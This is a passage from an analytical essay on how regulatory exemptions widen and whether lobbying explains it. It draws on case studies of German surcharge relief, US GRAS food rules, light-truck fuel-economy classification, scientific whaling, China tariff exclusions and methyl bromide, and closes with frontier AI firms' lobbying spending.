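In the early years a few hundred firms had relief from the surcharge. FÖS (2015), a think tank that campaigns for green taxes, found that the number of firms jumped from 2012 to 2013, while the amount of exempt electricity grew much less because the newcomers were smaller and less electricity-intensive. For 2018, 1,908 firms at 2,421 sites had relief of up to 90 percent, according to the news service Clean Energy Wire. Firms had applied for relief on 114 terawatt-hours, around a fifth of the electricity Germany used in 2016. The energy industry valued the relief at about €6.5 billion a year. The energy research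 firm Enerdata had estimated €4 billion for 2013, though part of the increase reflects a higher surcharge.

Other customers paid for this directly. Ignoring the small amounts that exempt firms still paid, the surcharge was

surcharge per kWh = cost to recover / electricity that pays in full.

Suppose, with invented figures, that renewables cost €20 billion and the country uses 500 TWh. If everyone pays, the surcharge is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If 100 TWh of that use becomes exempt, everyone else pays 5 cents, though renewables cost no more. Something like this happened in 2014. IWR (2014), a German renewable-energy institute, reported that the cost had barely risen, from €16 billion in 2012 to €16.2 billion in 2013, and blamed part of the next surcharge increase on the growing number of exempt companies.

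The Öko-Institut (2015), an environmental research institute, attributed 1.37 cents of the surcharge of 6.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to the relief, or about €48 a year for a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Willams (2014) reported that BASF's chief executive had claimed the full surcharge could cost the chemical company around €400 million a year at its Ludwigshafen site alone. He had an obvious interest in giving a high figure, but even a tenth of it, €40 million a year, would pay for a great deal of lobbying.

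CleanTechnica's *More German Companies Applying For Exemption From Full Renewables Surcharge* (2016) reports that Germany's Greens worried the low threshold gave firms using just over 1 GWh no reason to invest in efficiency, since using less power could disqualify them from the surcharge relief.

This exemption did draw public criticism, according to Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, because firms qualified by crossing a threshold, with little regard to whether they faced foreign competition. In December 2013 the European Commission, which polices state aid in the EU, opened an investigation into whether the discounts were unlawful subsidies. A month later, Agora Energiewende's *Study* (2014) included an Öko-Institut calculation that the surcharge could fall by 20 percent if only energy- and export-intensive companies got relief and people who generated their own power contributed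 to it.

The German government and the Commission largely agreed on a new scheme in April 2014, which limited relief to listed sectors. Willams reported that about 400 firms would lose part of their exemption but still pay no more than 20 percent of the surcharge, and that chemical companies generating their own power would keep their full exemption. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government had estimated in its response to the Commission's draft guidelines that a sector list would remove 30 TWh from the scheme but add 50 TWh.

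FÖS found that the reform, although meant to narrow the relief, reduced neither the number of exempt firms nor the amount of exempt electricity, and that both rose in 2015. The government later told the Bundestag that the 2014 law had effectively stabilised the exempt amount. Both statements can be true if the rise was small. Requests for relief, at least, soon grew again. Clean Energy Wire's *Applications for renewables surcharge exemption rise* (2018) gives 107.4 TWh requested in 2017 and 119 TWh for 2019. The relief ended only because the government cut the surcharge to zero in July 2022. Since then, the federal budget has funded support for renewables.

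### Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

In 1958 the US Congress required companies to get approval for a food additive before selling it. It exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. There was little point in asking a company to prove the safety of salt or vinegar, and an ingredient used in food before 1958 could qualify through a history of common use.

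The exemption's wording does not require the FDA itself to determine that experts agree. *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that a company may therefore reach that conclusion itself and start using the substance without telling the agency. The text of the exemption has stayed much the same, but companies now use it for newly developed substances as well as pantry staples. The exemption has widened through looser interpretation, much of it by the companies themselves.

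The agency accepted the practice. In 1997 it proposed a voluntary notice system, which it made final in 2016. A company that sends a notice may get a letter saying that the FDA has no questions. If the review goes badly, the company can ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FDA wants a change partly because some products stayed on the market after companies did this. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that voluntary notices left both the FDA and the public short of information.

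Nobody can say how large the exemption is, because a company that decides its own GRAS status need not leave any public trace. The German government could count exempt firms because each had to apply. It is also hard to say who lobbied for the GRAS exemption. Every company with a new ingredient could save the time and expense of approval, but a company that decides its own case has no official to persuade. The FDA had a reason not to intervene, since it long held that mandatory notices would take too many resources. Consumers had no way of learning about the decisions, so they could not object to them.

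The exemption attracted national attention when it became part of the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" campaign. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to look into ending companies' power to decide for themselves. In Wilson's terms he acted as a political entrepreneur, though he was trying to narrow an exemption rather than pass a rule. The White House budget office began reviewing a draft in December 2025, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS*, and the FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026. Comments are open until 9 December.

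The proposal would require companies to notify the FDA, but they could keep selling during the review, according to another law firm's commentary, Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026). Venable's *A Paradigm Shift, FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification* (2026) explains that failure to notify would not be a violation in itself, but the FDA would take it into account when choosing which substances to examine. The proposal also has seven exceptions of its own for human food.

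Under the FDA's proposed rule, companies already using self-approved substances would face lighter requirements than newcomers. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes a "streamlined submission" for substances on the market when the rule takes effect, which would cover basic facts and uses but not the full safety case. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026), that route would stay open for a year, and the FDA could ask for full notices later. This accommodates companies that relied on the old practice, but it means they would submit the least information about substances people already eat.

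If the FDA finalises the rule, the exempt share of ingredients would hardly shrink, because a GRAS substance would still need no approval, but outsiders could see and dispute many more of the decisions. Companies would have 18 months to comply after the rule took effect. The rule may not be finalised, however, and Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) predicts a debate over whether the FDA has the legal authority to require notices and the capacity to handle them.

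### Light trucks

American fuel-economy rules, which Congress created in 1975, require each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average in miles per gallon (mpg). Trucks got a separate, easier standard so that the rules would not penalise vehicles people bought for work. Around 2000, a maker's cars had to average 27.5 mpg and its light trucks 20.7. The truck category is a partial exemption, and its size is the share of new vehicles that count as trucks.

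According to the EPA (2026), trucks' share of production grew from less than a fifth in model year 1975 to a record 66 percent in model year 2024, while the share of sedans and wagons fell from more than 80 percent to less than 25 percent. The EPA applies today's definitions to every year in its data, so changes in the definition cannot have produced the rise. It probably happened both because buyers wanted different vehicles and because makers built vehicles that fitted the category.

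Lighter sport utility vehicles (SUVs) give the best evidence that makers designed vehicles to qualify as trucks. Most SUVs rated under 6,000 pounds when fully loaded count as cars if they have two-wheel drive, but the four-wheel-drive version of the same model can count as a truck if it meets requirements such as ground clearance. Among SUVs that weigh up to about 3,700 pounds empty, 77 percent met the truck definition in model year 2024, the highest share since at least 2000. Drivers in snowy places have good reasons to want four-wheel drive, so the rule alone doesn't explain the figure. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, accepts that its rules mattered. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to change them, it wrote that separate standards for cars and trucks had led makers to almost stop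 building station wagons and to build minivans and crossovers instead.

Chrysler's PT Cruiser is the best-known vehicle of this kind. Its platform came from the Dodge Neon, a small car, but Chrysler flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable, which CBS News reported was enough for regulators to accept it as a truck. The EPA held it to the emissions standards for cars (Maynard, 2000, *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser*). A Chrysler spokesman said of truck status that "the primary advantage is CAFE", the fuel-economy standards (Automotive News, 2002, quoted in The Autopian).

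Counting car-based vehicles as trucks helped companies because the rules average fuel economy across each fleet, dividing total miles by total fuel and assuming that every vehicle travels the same distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes 900,000 trucks averaging 20.4 mpg, below the truck standard of 20.7. If it adds 100,000 car-based vehicles that do 25 mpg and count as trucks, the average rises to 20.8 and the company complies. Suppose it also makes 900,000 cars averaging 27.6 mpg, just above the car standard of 27.5. If the same 100,000 vehicles counted as cars, they would lower that average to 27.3 and the company would miss the car standard. Classifying one model as a truck can therefore bring both fleets into compliance and let the company sell more pickups with low fuel economy.

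Ford tried to avoid a tariff by importing vans with rear seats and then removing them. Importers pay a 25 percent duty on trucks but have normally paid 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles. Ford brought in Transit Connect vans with a second row of seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and had the seats removed soon after the vans cleared customs so that it could sell them as cargo vans. The Court of International Trade ruled for Ford in 2017, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2019, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims. Some accounts wrongly attribute this practice to Chrysler, which left the seats in its car and wanted it to count as a truck because the fuel rules favour trucks.

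Carmakers also asked NHTSA for rulings on vehicles they had not yet built. According to NHTSA's reply, Saab asked whether a model still being designed, with rear seats that made way for a load floor, would qualify. Another maker asked about a vehicle whose second and third rows could both be removed, and NHTSA's answer disclosed only as much of the maker's letter as readers needed to understand the ruling. Rulings like these let a company settle a vehicle's classification before spending money on tooling.

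NHTSA tightened its definition of a light truck in 2006. From model year 2008, a vehicle qualifying because of its seats needed at least three rows of them as well as a flat cargo floor, as a later NHTSA letter explains. The PT Cruiser no longer qualified, but minivans and four-wheel-drive SUVs still did, and the truck share kept rising.

In September 2026 NHTSA went further, with changes that apply from model year 2030, as the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) sets out. Three rows of seats will no longer make a vehicle a truck. To qualify as an off-road vehicle, a vehicle will have to meet all four of the agency's measures of clearance and approach angle, and a new test will measure its capacity for work. NHTSA expects many crossovers, SUVs and minivans to be reclassified as cars. The Department of Transportation said this would end the incentive to alter designs for the sake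 of classification, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*.

But NHTSA narrowed the category while weakening the whole programme. The same rule lowers the expected average for all new vehicles in model year 2031 from 49.3 mpg to 34.9, and Congress had already cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero. These changes make truck status worth much less to carmakers, so they have less reason to seek it. The industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had told the agency that makers could not meet the earlier standards at an acceptable cost. It asked for relief for all makers, whereas individual firms had sought rulings on their own models.

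### Whales killed for research

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, created a commission that sets catch limits. Article VIII lets each member government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit, and exempts those catches from the rest of the treaty. It also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat is lawful.

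The clause mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. Japan killed fewer than a thousand whales under it in roughly three decades. Then the commission set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which would have exempted it from the ban, but withdrew the objection under American pressure. In the 1987–88 season it began an Antarctic research programme, under which it killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons.

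A second programme, which began in 2005, doubled the yearly target to about 850 minke whales and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 500 to 680 in each of the next four, and 103 to 266 in each of the four after that. It took a few fin whales and no humpbacks. The Japanese government blamed the falling catches largely on sabotage by activists, who chased its ships across the Southern Ocean.

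The exemption had very few beneficiaries. One research institute held the permits, one company ran the ships, and meat sales covered part of the costs. They had little need to lobby anyone beyond their own government, which decided how many whales the research required. The commission's scientists could criticise a permit but not refuse it, and most objectors lived abroad and could not vote in Japan.

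Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against the second programme in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. The court assessed whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. It did not judge Japan's motives, and it accepted that selling meat does not by itself make a hunt commercial. It found the programme unreasonable mainly because Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill and had given little thought to non-lethal methods. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

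Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In 2015 it said it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, and started a new programme with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, well under half the old target. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, which ended its Antarctic hunt. So the judgment reduced the use of the exemption, but the government of those who gained from it could still replace one programme with another or leave the convention.

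The share of Japanese whaling done under the clause rose abruptly when the commercial ban took effect, although the clause's wording did not change. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since any exempt whaling becomes a large share of the total once the rest is illegal. The rise in the exempt catch from fewer than a thousand whales to more than 6,700 is stronger evidence that hunters moved into the exemption.

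### The four cases compared

These exemptions served anywhere from one institute to well over a thousand firms, although Olson's reasoning suggests that small groups of beneficiaries should do best. Legislators added most of the German firms by lowering the threshold, much as the official in Peltzman's model spreads gains to win support. Vague categories seem to have affected how exemptions widened more than whether they did. Germany's relief depended on numerical thresholds, so widening it took votes in parliament, whereas companies and governments could stretch "generally recognized as safe" or "scientific research" without a vote.

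Publicity did not prevent widening either, although it helped critics later. Germany and Japan scaled back their exemptions only after an outside body intervened, and in both cases the beneficiaries kept much of what they had. The table does not show whether lobbying caused the widening, and four cases are too few to settle that question.

| Exemption | Beneficiaries | Clarity of the category | Who classified | Public attention |
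|---|---|---|---|---|
| German surcharge relief | A few hundred firms, later about 1,900 | High: numerical lines, then also a list of sectors | A federal office, applying criteria set by parliament | High by 2013 |
| GRAS food ingredients | Any company with a new ingredient | Low: depends on what experts accept | The companies themselves | Low for decades, high from 2025 |
| Light trucks | About a dozen large carmakers | Medium: precise tests, but easy to design towards | NHTSA, through its rules and letters to makers | Occasional press criticism |
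| Scientific whaling | One institute and its fleet operator | Low: the treaty does not define scientific research | The government whose nationals hunted | High, mostly outside Japan |

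## Is lobbying really the cause?

Somebody gained each time one of those four exemptions widened, but Kahn's objection implies that this does not show who caused the change. Legislators who learn from experience, overworked officials, judges, engineers and new governments can also widen an exemption. Separating these explanations from public choice requires finding something that each predicts and public choice does not.

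### What else could widen an exemption

Lawmakers often write a rule before they know much about the hazard. If a mistake could be very harmful, it makes sense to cover too much at first and release the safe cases later. Exemptions from such a rule would mostly widen even without lobbying, so widening alone doesn't distinguish this explanation from public choice. The two explanations differ on when exemptions change and who benefits. Officials who were correcting a rule would widen an exemption soon after new evidence arrived, including for people who had never asked, and would narrow it just as readily when evidence showed greater danger. Public choice theorists expect unorganised people to wait for exemptions, and expect narrowing to be hard because the firms that would lose from it are organised.

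The rival explanation for small-firm exemptions is that fixed costs fall more heavily on small firms. Suppose a rule costs each firm $10,000 plus $100 per worker and brings the public a benefit of $600 per worker. If the exemption costs nothing to administer, the rule is worth imposing only on firms with more than 20 workers. If amendments then complicate the rule and raise the fixed cost to $25,000, a legislature that cared only about efficiency would raise the exemption threshold to 50 workers. Bradford's model supports such exemptions whatever assumptions go into it, though less clearly once administrative costs are counted.

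This account predicts that thresholds will follow fixed costs, and that the smallest firms will get relief whether or not they are organised. It can't explain relief for the largest firms, which were the first to benefit in Germany. It also explains why an exemption is wide better than why it widens. The studies that Bradford reviewed found that large firms' cost advantage persists long after a rule is introduced, so the efficient threshold should change only if the rule or the economy does.

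An exempt sector can also grow without lobbying, because firms choose out of self-interest to stay small. *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article by Douglas and Land Pejoska, shows that lighter rules for small firms can raise the net benefit of regulation but also discourage those firms from growing.

An agency with too few staff may stop checking whether firms qualify for an exemption. It would then accept weak claims from everyone, and accept more of them when its budget fell or its workload grew. Public choice theorists instead expect leniency to depend on who is asking. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* tests a similar prediction on the EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act. It compares firms that had given money to candidates who won an election by less than five percentage points with firms whose candidates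 lost by less than five. Luck decides many such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Their emissions did not differ, and the EPA opened investigations into them about equally often, but the firms whose candidates had won incurred fewer and smaller penalties.

A general staff shortage would have spared both groups. However, the study concerns non-enforcement, and a firm that escapes a penalty is still subject to the rule. Lobbying and understaffing are also not fully separate explanations, since Congress sets the EPA's budget and firms can lobby for a smaller one.

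Courts widen an exemption when they hold that a legislature may not exempt one group and refuse a similar one, much as Dutch judges did with assisted dying. If courts were the main cause, exemptions would widen after judgments and would reach groups with neither money nor organisation. Some exemptions would also disappear, because a court can end unequal treatment by striking the exemption down. This explanation is harder to separate from lobbying, because a trade association may pay for the lawsuit.

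Technology can widen an exemption without any decision, as when advances in AI make a compute threshold outdated. The exempt share would then rise in every country with the same threshold, whether its AI industry was strong or weak. Public choice theorists would have to explain only why nobody updated the threshold. They can do that fairly easily, since firms that like the outdated threshold only have to block an amendment.

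If exemptions widen because the governing ideology has changed, many rules should loosen at once, including rules on industries that gave the new government nothing, and the next government should tighten some of them again. Public choice theorists instead predict that relief goes to the industries that have the most at stake and are the best organised, under any kind of government.

### Who escaped the tariffs on China

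Testing these predictions requires records of applicants who were refused an exemption. The tariffs that the Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from July 2018 produced such records. They came to cover about $550 billion of imports a year. Importers could apply to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which administered the tariffs, to have a product exempted for a year. USTR's stated criteria were whether the tariff would cause significant harm to American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

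*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,015 applications from publicly traded firms, of which the USTR approved 14.6 percent. It estimated how much approval depended on a firm's political spending in the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, controlling for the official criteria, product type, industry, and firm size and finances. A one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republican candidates, measured relative to the firm's assets, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying expenditure raised it by 2.15 points.

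The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most informative of these results. Fotak and colleagues read the pattern as an exchange of favours. A firm that lobbies may give officials useful facts that may justify an exemption, but giving money to Democrats doesn't make those facts any worse.

They also tested several rival explanations. They left out firms in solidly Republican states, which China had targeted in retaliation, and controlled for whether a state's senators favoured trade and how many people a firm employed. They looked separately at products for which several companies had applied and received different answers, which holds the merits of the product roughly constant. The results for contributions held in all these tests. The result for lobbying lost its statistical significance once they compared firms within the same state, so the evidence that lobbying itself worked is weaker.

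The official criteria mattered more than politics. Products on a list associated with "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan, were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval. Fotak and colleagues call this estimate nearly implausible and explain that officials virtually never approved such products. They calculate that without political spending the USTR would have approved about 930 of the applications instead of 1,024, so politics widened the exemption by about a tenth. The 94 extra approvals are those that political spending won minus those it prevented, so it must have changed more than 94 decisions. It may have affected who escaped the tariffs more than how many did.

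Steel and aluminium tariffs, also from 2018, provide a comparison. The Department of Commerce handled the exemption applications, published them, invited objections and was overseen by an Inspector General. Among 14,671 applications from publicly traded firms, neither contributions nor lobbying made any measurable difference. Fotak and colleagues credit the stronger oversight. That may be right, but officials approved 89 percent of these applications, so firms had little need for political influence.

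Organised opponents can matter too. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examines an older system in which Congress suspended tariffs on individual products. According to Fotak and colleagues, the later published version found that a suspension was less likely when other firms voiced opposition. A public choice theorist would expect this, but so would someone who thinks legislators learn about real harm from objections.

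The China study covers one administration. Fotak and colleagues wrote in a brief for the Cato Institute that they were then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed. If a Democratic administration favoured Democratic donors in the same way, it would be hard to attribute the Republican results to ideology.

### What lobbying buys in Congress

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined legislation instead of individual applications. Kang split the energy bills of the 2007–2008 Congress into 538 separate policies, such as a tax credit or an emissions rule. Because provisions often reappear in other bills after the original bill fails, Kang used text-matching software to follow each policy from bill to bill. A tax credit for solar power, for example, passed as part of the law that bailed out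 the financial industry. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law.

Of the policies on which all four main energy lobbies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) were active, 22.9 percent became law, against 0.6 percent of the rest. Lobbying may have caused this difference, or lobbies may be more active on policies that already have a chance of passing. To separate the two effects, Kang built a model in which each lobby decides whether to take part and how much to spend, based on what the policy is worth to it, what the other lobbies do, and how likely the policy is to pass anyway.

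Kang estimates that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only about 0.05 percentage points. Where lobbies worked on both sides, about 20 percent of their effects cancelled out. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent, because the policies were worth so much. The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal lobby, so a change of 0.05 points was worth about $400,000. The coal lobby spent about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied over.

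So lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely decides the outcome. A firm's spending on an exemption shows that it expects a return, but is weak evidence that lobbying explains why the exemption widened.

Kang also found that money spent against a policy has more effect than money spent for one. A single lobby spending $3 million would lower a policy's chance of enactment by at most about 1.2 percentage points, or raise it by at most 0.05. By these figures, lobbying looks much less attractive than in the earlier example for the four AI developers who want a wider tool exemption worth $400 million a year. A $3 million campaign for an amendment would be worth at most $200,000 to them jointly for each year the exemption lasted, so even ten years of gains would not cover it. But once they had the exemption, they would be spending to block changes to existing law, where their money would have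 more effect.

These estimates depend heavily on the model, because lobbying reports don't show how much a firm spent on each policy. The gap between supporters and opponents may disappear under a different formula for how money changes the odds. Kang warns against generalising to other subjects or other Congresses, and adds that lobbying may decide which proposals reach Congress, an effect the study does not measure. The study also does not cover agencies. A ruling that an evening reader counts as human direction needs one official's agreement, so pressure may affect it much more than it affects a statute.

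Repeated attempts also rarely succeeded in Kang's data. Of the 493 policies that failed in 2007–2008, legislators reintroduced 170 over the next four years, and two became law. Both concerned oil spills and passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. At least in energy policy, firms that keep asking Congress for the same thing succeed much less often than the 10 percent per request used in the earlier arithmetic.

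A broader 2009 study by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. As Kang describes it, they chose 98 policy issues at random, interviewed the main advocates and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. Lobbying in general had very little effect on policy. Groups with more resources did somewhat better, but only when they were defending the status quo. Baumgartner and colleagues gave several reasons why existing policy is hard to change. Attention is scarce, opponents can always point to unknown consequences, and a proposal has to survive committees, floor votes and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once.

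If that is generally true, most exemptions should stay as they are for long periods, and a theory in which organised firms steadily get what they want would predict more widening than actually occurs. Public choice theorists can reply that an exemption firms have already won is part of the status quo, so the firms' advantage then lies in keeping it.

### The exemptions that nobody writes about

Baumgartner and colleagues picked their issues at random, which almost nobody does when studying exemptions. An exemption that widens and enriches an industry attracts journalists, lawsuits and academic articles, while one that has stayed the same for forty years gets no attention, although it is just as relevant to whether lobbying works.

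Suppose a country has 1,000 exemptions and firms lobby to widen 600 of them. Legislators widen 60 of those 600 and 40 of the other 400. The rate is 10 percent in both groups, so lobbying has made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the 100 exemptions that widened will find that firms lobbied for 60 of them, and can easily write 60 convincing case studies that credit lobbying. The researcher can avoid this mistake only by also counting the 540 exemptions that firms lobbied to widen without success and the 360 that had no lobbying and did not widen.

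Few places keep a count of regulatory exemptions and how much activity they cover. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, notes that there is no way to search the US federal code for every small-business exemption and its details, so most of what people know about them is anecdotal. Coglianese and colleagues counted words that lift obligations, but word counts don't show how much activity each exemption covers or how that has changed.

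### Methyl bromide, an exemption that shrank

Because of the selection problem, it is worth looking at an exemption that shrank even though it had organised beneficiaries, such as the one for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Methyl bromide also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for critical uses. A government has to nominate each use, usually every year, and show that no feasible alternative exists and that existing stocks cannot meet the need. A technical committee assesses the request, and the treaty's members decide how much to allow.

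At first this looked like a typical case of creep. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that in March 2004 the members had allowed more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and that they added over 2,600 tonnes later that year. The Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against methyl bromide, blamed pressure from the Bush administration on behalf of growers, including Florida's tomato farmers. The United States got 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about 37 percent of its 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes, although by the network's account it had already cut its use to 30 percent. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows that American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005, but the panel cautions that owners may not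 make their stocks available for critical uses.

Then the exemption shrank every year for more than a decade. The table gives the panel's figures for industrialised countries in tonnes.

| Year | Requested | Approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
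| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 |

From 2017 to 2023 the members approved 34 or 35 tonnes a year, and for 2024 they approved less than 4. Developing countries, which had until 2015 to stop, received 333 tonnes for that year, 388 for 2016 and 19 for 2023. The only request for 2025 came from Canada, which asked for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The government there does not accept the main chemical alternatives because of concerns about groundwater.

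The members approved at least four fifths of what industrialised countries requested in every year in the table, so the exemption shrank mainly because governments asked for less. They probably did so mainly because growers found other ways to control pests. Governments may also have limited their requests because they knew they would have to justify them to a technical committee.

A public choice theorist could still explain why the exemption shrank. As alternatives improved, the exemption became worth less to growers, so they had less reason to lobby for it. Companies that sold the alternatives gained from every cut. Governments whose farmers had already paid to switch did not want to help foreign competitors. And because each exemption expired, growers had to win a new one every year, while their opponents never had to pass a repeal. These explanations are reasonable, but they would have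 been hard to give in 2004, when the same theorist would probably have predicted growth. Public choice explanations of deregulation were also easier to give afterward than in advance.

The figures for individual countries give the theory more support. The European Union received 4,393 tonnes for 2005 and nothing from 2009 onwards, while the United States received an exemption every year until 2016. By 2014 the United States accounted for 91 percent of the industrialised countries' total. Differences in soils, crops and pesticide approvals could also help explain this. Organised growers could well have slowed the American decline, but they did not reverse it.

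The decline in exemptions also overstates the decline in use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel suspects that countries hold around 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks, which users may be drawing on without an exemption. A separate exemption covers fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, mostly of traded goods. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, the treaty requires countries to report these uses but sets no schedule for reducing them. The panel found that some countries were unsure which of their stocks were for quarantine. If some farmers or traders moved to the quarantine exemption, part of the decline would only be relabelling.

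### How much does the theory explain?

Public choice theory seems to best explain who gets an exemption and why it is hard to take away. Donors to the party in power did better in the China tariff programme, connected polluters paid less, and the defenders of existing law had an advantage in Congress. The theory explains the growth of exemptions less well. Of these studies, only the tariff study measures an effect on how much escapes a rule. It puts the effect at about a tenth of approvals, in a programme with little oversight, and found no such effect in the steel programme. Lobbying barely changed the odds of energy legislation, and the methyl bromide exemption almost vanished although its beneficiaries were organised.

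Lobbying probably explains less than half of the widening that happens through votes and formal applications. It may explain more when officials quietly reinterpret a rule, but nobody has measured that. The quietest decisions also leave the fewest records, which is largely why Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture is hard to meet.

A few kinds of data would help separate the explanations. A country could keep a register of its exemptions, including routine ones, with yearly estimates of the share of the activity each one covers. Regulators could publish every request for a wider exemption, including those they refused, with the evidence they relied on. Accident rates inside the exemption would show whether officials had corrected a rule that was too strict or let in systems that should have stayed out. Timing would also help, because a widening that follows a court ruling, a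 budget cut or a technical advance suggests a different cause from one that follows a lobbying campaign.

The most direct test compares similar cases, as Fotak and colleagues did with rival applications for the same product. If the AI regulator received two systems with the same abilities and the same evening reader, and only the system from the better-connected developer qualified as a tool, neither learning nor technology could explain the difference. Understaffing might, if different officials had rushed the two files, but over many such pairs their mistakes should not consistently favour better-connected developers.

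## Do a few very rich firms make creep more likely?

On Olson's reasoning, a firm will lobby alone when it expects to gain more from an exemption than it costs to ask for it. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and each could gain enough to lobby alone for almost any exemption that mattered to its business. But these companies compete with one another and disagree about regulation, and voters have begun to notice them, all of which could slow exemption creep.

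### What the firms spend on lobbying

The frontier developers came late to lobbying. OpenAI first spent more than $1 million on it in a single quarter in 2026 (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026). The table shows five firms' spending on lobbying the US federal government, in millions of dollars. Except for Anthropic's 2025 total, the figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Raw Story and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* relayed its 2025 figures.

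| Firm | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia | almost 5 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.2 |

Other counts differ, perhaps because some include more of Alphabet's businesses. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter of 2026. Spending rose again from July to September, when Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting rule, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the other two.

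These sums are tiny compared with the firms' value, which is a better comparison than a year's revenue because an exemption can benefit a firm for many years. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and that Nvidia's market value is about $6 trillion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $8.4 million a year on lobbying, less than $6 for every $1 million of the valuation it is seeking.

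If a wider exemption added a hundredth of 1 percent to that $1.5 trillion valuation, it would be worth $150 million, and a quarter's lobbying would pay for itself by raising the chance of getting the exemption by 1.4 percentage points. Kang's estimates for energy legislation imply a much smaller effect, with a $3 million campaign for a policy paying off only if the policy is worth at least $6 billion to the lobby behind it. But $6 billion is only 0.4 percent of the valuation, so a frontier developer might lobby alone even at odds that would deter most other industries.

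The firms' wealth matters more in this calculation than their small number. If the exemption were worth $150 million to each of fifty firms, each could still afford the same campaign alone. Their small number mainly makes bargaining easier, as Olson expected of small groups.

Firms must disclose the subjects they lobby on, but the disclosures leave out most of what they ask for. Anthropic's subjects in the third quarter included export controls and AI provisions in a child-safety bill. OpenAI's included safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. That protection would in effect be an exemption from competition law, not from a limit on AI.

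### Election money

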